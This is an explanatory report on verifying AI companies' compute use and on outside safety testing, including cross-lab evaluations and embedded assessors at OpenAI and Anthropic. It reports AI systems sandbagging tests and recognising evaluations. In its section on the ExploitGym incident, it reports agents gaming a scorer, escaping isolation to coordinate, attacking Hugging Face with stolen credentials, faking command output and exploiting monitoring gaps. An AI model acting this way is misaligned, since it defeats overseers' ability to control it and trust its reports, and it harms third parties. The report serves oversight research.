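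The inspectors would be government staff or independent auditors with roughly the same access as a privileged employee. They would check that the compute declared as external inference served customers, and that the company wasn't training new models on customers' data or on AI-generated data bought from outside. AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

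The proposal doesn't say how often auditors should check the shares, but the accounting period makes a big difference. Over a year, 5% of a company's compute equals all its chips running for 18 days. A company that only had to meet the limit on average over the year could use its whole allowance on one large training run. If it had to meet the limit every month, it could use all its chips for only a day and a half at a time. Auditors could still visit less often, as long as the records showed each month separately.

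The proposal doesn't set a sample size either. A sample of 300 gives auditors a good chance of finding at least one example of work that makes up 1% of the total, but measuring a share precisely takes a larger sample. If auditors classified 300 random chip-hours and found 70% external inference, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. An error that large could hide a doubling of the compute used for capabilities, from 5% to 10%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 8,000 chip-hours. At ten minutes each, eight people would need a month to classify them, although software could presumably classify most of them.

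Safety research is harder to classify than customer traffic because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check mainly whether the company has published the work. If a company used its safety compute to improve its models, it would have to publish the results, and its competitors would benefit without paying for the research.

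But publication might discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, since competitors could copy them. The proposal would let auditors approve exceptions, and would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. Even with publication, AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the 25% spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly.

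The definition of safety work could also decide whether a company complies. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for the compute it uses to watch its models for dangerous behaviour. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute a job needs, it accounts for a sixth of the job's total. A company that monitored everything this way and counted it as safety work would be two thirds of the way to the 25% minimum without doing any research. The proposal reserves the 25% for published research, which seems to exclude monitoring, but it also mentions better monitoring as a possible use of safety compute.

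The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety minimum of 5% to 20% of compute now and negotiating auditors' access in advance. OpenAI began a pilot with outside assessors in November 2026. The summary of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as subjects of the assessments, but not how OpenAI divides its compute.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

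In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never got close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

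Outsiders had no way to check these figures, and even an inspector with full access would have had trouble deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, 1% to 2% in the first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment, which led to a dispute about whether the 20% was for the team alone or for safety work across the company.

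The words "secured to date" also matter because a company's capacity can grow after it makes the promise. Suppose a company could do 100 units of processing a year when it made such a promise, and its capacity then doubled every year. By the fourth year it could do 800 units. Giving the team 20 units a year would keep the most generous version of the promise, but the team's share would have fallen to 2.5%. At 5 units a year, the share would be 0.6%.

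Most of the evidence an auditor needed probably existed. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so it should have known how much each team received. But outsiders had no access to the budgets, and there was no prior written definition of which chips and whose work counted, or over what period.

The case also shows why relying on whistleblowers alone would be risky. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had never done so and would change the agreements.

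### Hidden sites, false alarms and secrets

The most basic objection to inspecting compute is that a company or government could keep some chips off the list inspectors sample from, so sampling would never find them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips. This works better for new chips than for those already sold. When a reader pointed out that the system described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would fail without reliable chip tracking, its author agreed and called tracking an upstream problem, more political than technical.

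A company could falsify records from known chips. Hashes, random timing and physical checks for tampering make this harder, and false records would also have to match power readings and what employees say. None of these checks is perfect, but a company hiding a violation has to get past all of them every time.

Accurate records that look false may be a bigger practical problem. If technical faults cause one in 1,000 checks of accurate records to fail, an audit of 300 such checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Treating every failure as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but inspectors who get used to explaining failures away will miss real violations. The two sides could measure the normal failure rate in a trial and agree beforehand on what happens after a failed check, such as a larger sample and then a visit. The draft leaves most of that procedure open. The procedure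 would matter even more if AI systems judged whether a job was allowed, because they would also make mistakes.

Companies and governments also worry about their secrets. The sealed room in the draft is meant to protect them, but it would hold valuable models and customer data alongside computers that the inspecting side controls, so even a small leak could be serious. But the room might need only about three racks of equipment, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together.

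Experts disagree about whether technology built into the hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Compliance with domestic rules is easier to verify, because a government can punish a company for tampering and an auditor for leaking. AI Futures Project expects auditors working inside the companies to be enough for domestic rules.

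## Testing AI models with rival laboratories and limited access

Records of chip use can show that a company trained a large model, but they reveal little about how the model behaves. Testers learn that by giving the model tasks and studying its responses. AI companies still do much of this testing themselves, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside testers are more independent, but testing a leading model well takes expertise, and many of the people who have it work for competitors.

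### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. They published their results on the same day in August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

Both companies tested models that were already public through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or Claude as customers use them.

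| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the right instructions, resisting trick prompts, inventing facts, scheming |
| Main criticism | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused up to 70% of hard factual questions and was often wrong on the rest |
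| Main praise | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was the best at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's |

Anthropic automated most of its testing. One copy of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations based on 250 scenarios, and another scored the results, usually without being told which model had produced them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with things like making drugs or planning attacks when their standing instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of this too but resisted more. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattery. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional.

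OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of these attempts but were weakest when a question asked how people had done something in the past. This phrasing also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini, which explained in detail how restaurant owners used to hide filthy kitchens from health inspectors.

To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 simulated jobs that tempted a model to break a promise, sabotage its work or lie about what it had done. OpenAI had designed the jobs with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and ran each one 100 times. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason before answering.

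Both companies rightly warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI tested Claude with some trick prompts that its testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and these could easily miss Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI's automatic grader also marked some careful answers as failures, more often for Claude. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on the 60 questions.

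### What a rival adds

The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it revealed new ones. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms broadly matched problems it was already working on, and it had previously reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to trick than its reasoning models. The tests that went furthest beyond OpenAI's usual ones covered odder behaviour. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters to expose unfair distribution without being told to. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about its own models' limitations in areas such as robustness and following instructions.

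A competitor has an obvious motive to look for faults, but it may hold back if the other side is about to publish a report on it. The two companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, much as accounting firms discussed draft peer reviews with the firms they were reviewing. Each also praised the other's models, so they were probably not using the tests to attack each other, but one friendly round isn't enough to tell whether they left anything out. An independent group could check by repeating some of the tests, since the models were public and Anthropic has been releasing its test materials.

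The results came too late to affect the decision to release the models, which people had already been using for some time. That use reassured Bowman and colleagues that major surprises were unlikely.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of joint safety tests. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the first round, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. The deal was not complete, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns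 grow*.

Under the proposed agreement, neither company would keep the other's data after testing. This would make it harder to train a competing model on the answers, but would also leave the tester without evidence if the developer disputed a finding. The companies could solve this with the kind of hash proposed for inspecting chips. The developer would store the conversations and the tester would keep only the hashes.

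### Antitrust law and trade secrets

American antitrust law makes companies cautious about cooperating with competitors. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms for most others. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter cooperation, even when the companies would probably win in court. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only public models partly for this reason.

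Testing a competitor's unreleased model raises harder antitrust questions, because the tester learns what the competitor is about to sell, and perhaps when, and could adjust its own prices or release dates. The legal risk grows if the companies also agree to hold back any model that fails a test, since a court could see that as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust violation. Antitrust law is therefore most likely to obstruct testing agreements that attach consequences to failure.

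Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could extend a law that protects joint research but currently excludes agreements to restrict output, or copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 but hadn't issued them by mid-2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central.

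The companies disagree about how serious the problem is. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, worries that the leading companies could use safety standards to protect their lead. An exemption limited to testing and publishing results would give them less opportunity to do that than one that let them jointly decide which models to release.

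Trade secrets also limit testing, and both the developer and the tester have them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep their test questions private. If a rival sends its questions through the developer's API, the developer may be able to read them and train its next model to pass. The next results would then look better for the same reason that KPMG's would have if it had fixed only the audits on the leaked list.

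Companies can avoid some of these problems by going through an intermediary. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have voluntarily agreed to share information. He expects direct cooperation to allow a deeper exchange of expertise. But an independent tester could examine two companies' unreleased models without telling either one about the other's plans.

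### How much access an auditor needs

A tester who can only send requests and read replies has *black-box* access. Developers can also show her how confident the model was in its answer, or the numbers it calculated while producing it. A neural network calculates in stages called layers. Access to the *hidden layers*, which lie between the input and the output, is one form of *white-box* access. Developers are reluctant to grant it because it could expose their methods.

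Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps compared with other things an auditor might ask for. For three audit tasks, they trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. They varied three resources together: the depth of access to the model, the number of queries or conversations available, and the size of the probe, which stood for the auditor's computing power.

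The simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The largest possible gap is 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

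An auditor can measure a gap in approval rates between two groups from a model's answers, without looking inside the model. If the model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in the other, an auditor who tests 50 people from each group will estimate the 10-point gap with a margin of error of about 19 points. Testing 5,000 from each group reduces the margin to about 2 points.

In the next task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The score is how often the probe would pick out the manipulated answer when shown one manipulated and one honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Full access raised the average to about 0.69. Part of that gain came from the layer closest to the input, which probably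 keeps information about the input that later layers lose. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score for this task is the chance of distinguishing a lie from an honest reply. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one closest to the output.

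| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The table also shows that more conversations can partly make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An auditor who needs a score of 0.90 can get it from 100 or fewer conversations with one hidden layer. If the developer refuses to show any layers, she can ask for 3,000 conversations instead. But she can't reach 0.98 that way with the amounts of data in the study. For manipulated answers, extra data can't make up for the lowest level of access, because more yes-or-no predictions didn't improve the score.

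The trade-off between access and extra conversations also varies between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access therefore added much more on Mistral's model, although extra conversations could make up for layers the auditor couldn't see. A rule that gave every auditor the same access would give them more than they need for some models and too little for others.

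These results depend on conditions that real auditors rarely have. The models in the first two tasks used only five pieces of information about each case, so they were far simpler than a commercial chatbot. The probes also learned from labelled examples, and an auditor looking for lies in a new model doesn't usually have thousands of replies already labelled as honest or dishonest.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to 0.5. More training conversations usually lowered these scores slightly, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies in their examples. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would be badly overconfident if the model lied in a new way. However, Goyal and colleagues tried only certain probe designs, and a better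 method might do better with the same access.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

Even an auditor with plenty of queries and good access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to do this. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the cars ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating.

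The road tests worked because they measured the same gases under conditions that the software didn't identify as a test. Testing more cars in the laboratory wouldn't have helped, because they all would have passed.

AI researchers describe a similar problem, called *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by trial and error. Some models looked for the files that would grade their work and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

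O'Brien says in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. This can be consistent with a visible awareness rate of only 20.6%, because a model may be able to identify a test when asked but seldom mention it in its own reasoning. The rate may therefore understate how often models recognise tests.

There is experimental evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Hobbhahn reports that models behaved badly in secret more often after researchers removed this awareness, and less often after researchers added it. Removing it might also change other things about a model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the two results together make it hard to argue that awareness has no effect.

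Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 20% of tests, an auditor will measure a rate of 8.2%, which is close enough to the true 10% to be useful. If it recognises 90%, the auditor will measure 1.9%. The error may be larger if models mostly recognise extreme scenarios, which are often designed to reveal the worst behaviour. In Anthropic's water supply test, the software playing the user drew GPT-4.1's attention to a list of press contacts, a step that Bowman and colleagues called "somewhat gratuitous" and that might have led a more capable model to suspect a test.

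Models can also deliberately do badly on tests. One of OpenAI's scheming tests led o3 to believe that a high score would cause its developer to remove some of its abilities, and the model reasoned about giving wrong answers to keep its score at 50%. This shows that o3 considered failing when it had a reason to. It doesn't show that o3 could recognise a test, because the prompt announced that this was one.

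The Volkswagen case differs from AI testing in several ways. Engineers wrote the cars' software to cheat, and investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model may learn to behave differently under test without anybody intending it, and there may be no single piece of code to find. The laboratory test for cars was also fixed and public, while a model might react to any detail that seems artificial and could misclassify real use as a test.

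AI also has no good equivalent of the road test. Exhaust readings and Gujarat's smokestack readings are easy to check, but serious misbehaviour by a model may be rare, hard to recognise and different each time. Records of real use are the closest substitute, but they are private and show harm only after it has happened. Even without trickery, it is "very difficult" to know whether test results apply elsewhere, Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

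Unlike inspectors of factories and nuclear plants, AI testers can run the same model thousands of times with small changes. With enough access, they can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see what it does. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason.

The developer also knows which account a rival tester is using, so it could give that account a better-behaved model than customers get. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic did this in 2025. A tester could check for this by sending some of the same questions from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers, although those accounts would still have the usual filters on.

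### What testing the finished model leaves out

A test of a finished model shows what it does in the chosen scenarios, but not how it came to behave that way. Suppose a model often lied midway through training, and its developers then penalised every lie they caught. The finished model might have stopped lying, or it might have learned to lie only when nobody would notice. It would pass the same tests either way. Someone who had seen the earlier versions, the penalties and the failed tests would have a better chance of telling which had happened.

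Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs. Reviewers would examine sensitive material inside the company and publish only a conclusion, such as whether the records support the developer's claim that a model isn't scheming. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders could learn, but it argues that recognising how scheming develops takes different expertise, which developers don't need for building products. A few outside organisations could build that expertise and use it at many companies.

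Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while one with only API access failed. A single exercise with a planted objective doesn't show how well reviewers would find one that developers hadn't planted. Apollo also has an interest in companies adopting the reviews it recommends, because it would be an obvious candidate to carry them out.

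Testing a model only at release misses later changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends testing at intervals over a model's life, for instance when it gets new tools or when outside research makes it more capable. If a company uses a model internally before releasing it, a test at release also comes too late to catch problems during that period.

The main objection to deeper access is that it weakens security and evaluators' independence. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) support looking beyond a model's answers, but warn that this requires safeguards for the company's data and for the evaluators. Reviewing a training run may also mean working inside the company for weeks or months, on the company's terms. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Evaluators who need the company's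 permission to return have a reason to soften criticism, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Publishing only the conclusion protects the company's secrets, but readers then have to trust the reviewer, as investors had to trust Deloitte's favourable report on Andersen. A second reviewer could recheck some of the conclusions, but the company would have to show the same secrets to another group of outsiders.

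Apollo's plan to share experts between companies adds to this problem. A reviewer who has studied training runs at several competitors is better at spotting what is unusual in the next one. She also knows more about their methods than any one of them does, so each company has to trust her not to tell the others what she learned.

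## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company for weeks or months with agreed access. In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit such assessors and give them roughly the same access as an employee. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers.

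The best-known break-in began as a test in July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research.

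The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

### What the investigators established

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

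ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

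The evidence improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

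This was a good way to test OpenAI's own list, because the board provided a second record to compare it with. OpenAI supplied both records, though, so the second wasn't fully independent. Before OpenAI copied the board, the agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had altered the board.

The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

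At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained command output that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators might have missed a more ambitious one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 (the private version had more than 100) and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to say whether they thought the cuts mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, the published report omitted nothing important to their conclusions.

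They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

### Using AI to read the records

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many had millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 32 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material and pick out passages for them to check.

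These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Even simple measurements depended on how the investigators put the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

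Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was also a problem because it had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

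A second opinion adds little if both analysts share a bias, as at Davis-Besse. A rival company's model might have been a better back-check, but OpenAI would have had to trust that company with the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. They trusted their account of the attack less than they would trust an account of a simpler incident that people could read for themselves. But they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

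According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller investigation would trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and test whether the company's planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months. Shorter investigations could still give the public the basic facts sooner.

### An earlier review of four companies

METR had already tried a broader kind of inspection. In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, METR examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies could act against their developers. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* describes a 320-page report to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed.

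The main finding was that agents could secretly start small operations without permission and exploit gaps in monitoring, but these operations would not survive a thorough investigation. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misbehaviour, of which about 25 involved deception. Five of those could have fooled a user who looked again.

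The incident figures cover only cases that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common deception is. Part of the review also relied on a questionnaire. This let METR cover four companies at once, but each company's answers are only as accurate as its knowledge of its own agents.

The review was also soon out of date. OpenAI researchers later told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months after the period METR had examined.

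### A trial inside OpenAI

While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing how an embedded assessment might work. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building.

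The assessors found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to independently reveal where it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore had less information than readers of the Hugging Face report, although the researchers had seen more of OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

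### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the calculations inside AI models). The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a term that these sources don't specify.

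| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a second test of its monitoring | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | What happens inside models during training |
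| Access to employees | Chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Approved by OpenAI | Approved by OpenAI | Approved by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's redaction rights | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | — | Trade secrets and other non-public information | — |
| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, on released models only | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

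Apollo's assignment is the closest to what critics of finished-model testing have asked for. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. To check the first claim, Apollo will see training data, intermediate versions of models and records of how OpenAI intervened. If all six people work full time, they will have about 520 working days in total, compared with 18 for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

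Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. This is a serious gap because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them without the public learning what they were.

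ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the assessments as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. None of the four firms had published results under the new agreements by late November.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named its first embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic gave METR deeper access and said it was sorting outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier. Press reports give no end date for any of these arrangements.

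| | Accenture | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | — | Six | — |
| Scope | Testing models, including whether they behave as intended | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Access | Announced as similar to an employee's | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | What a narrow review needs |
| Access to employees | — | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | — |
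| Redaction and publication | More limited rights than METR's | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | — |
| Other business ties | A joint business group with Anthropic | Free use of models | — |

METR's staff have Anthropic computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the neural network design of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

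These rights are much stronger than those METR had before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people at Anthropic will struggle to keep up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called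 the same agreement the best news he had seen all week.

Krell is right that six people can't review everything, but that matters less if they can choose what to review and the company can't predict their choice. The PCAOB relies on the same principle. The greater risk is that the assessors spend their time on whatever the company finds easiest to show them.

### Who chooses and who pays

The AI companies choose their own assessors, unlike the plants under Gujarat's new rules. METR and Transluce accept no fee, which removes one reason to please the company, but they still need the company's permission to return.

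METR has acknowledged this. NPR quotes its disclosure that working with unreleased models, and getting computing power without paying the full cost, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing in six days.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. Anthropic lists financial independence among the conditions for a good evaluator, but NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible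 conflict.

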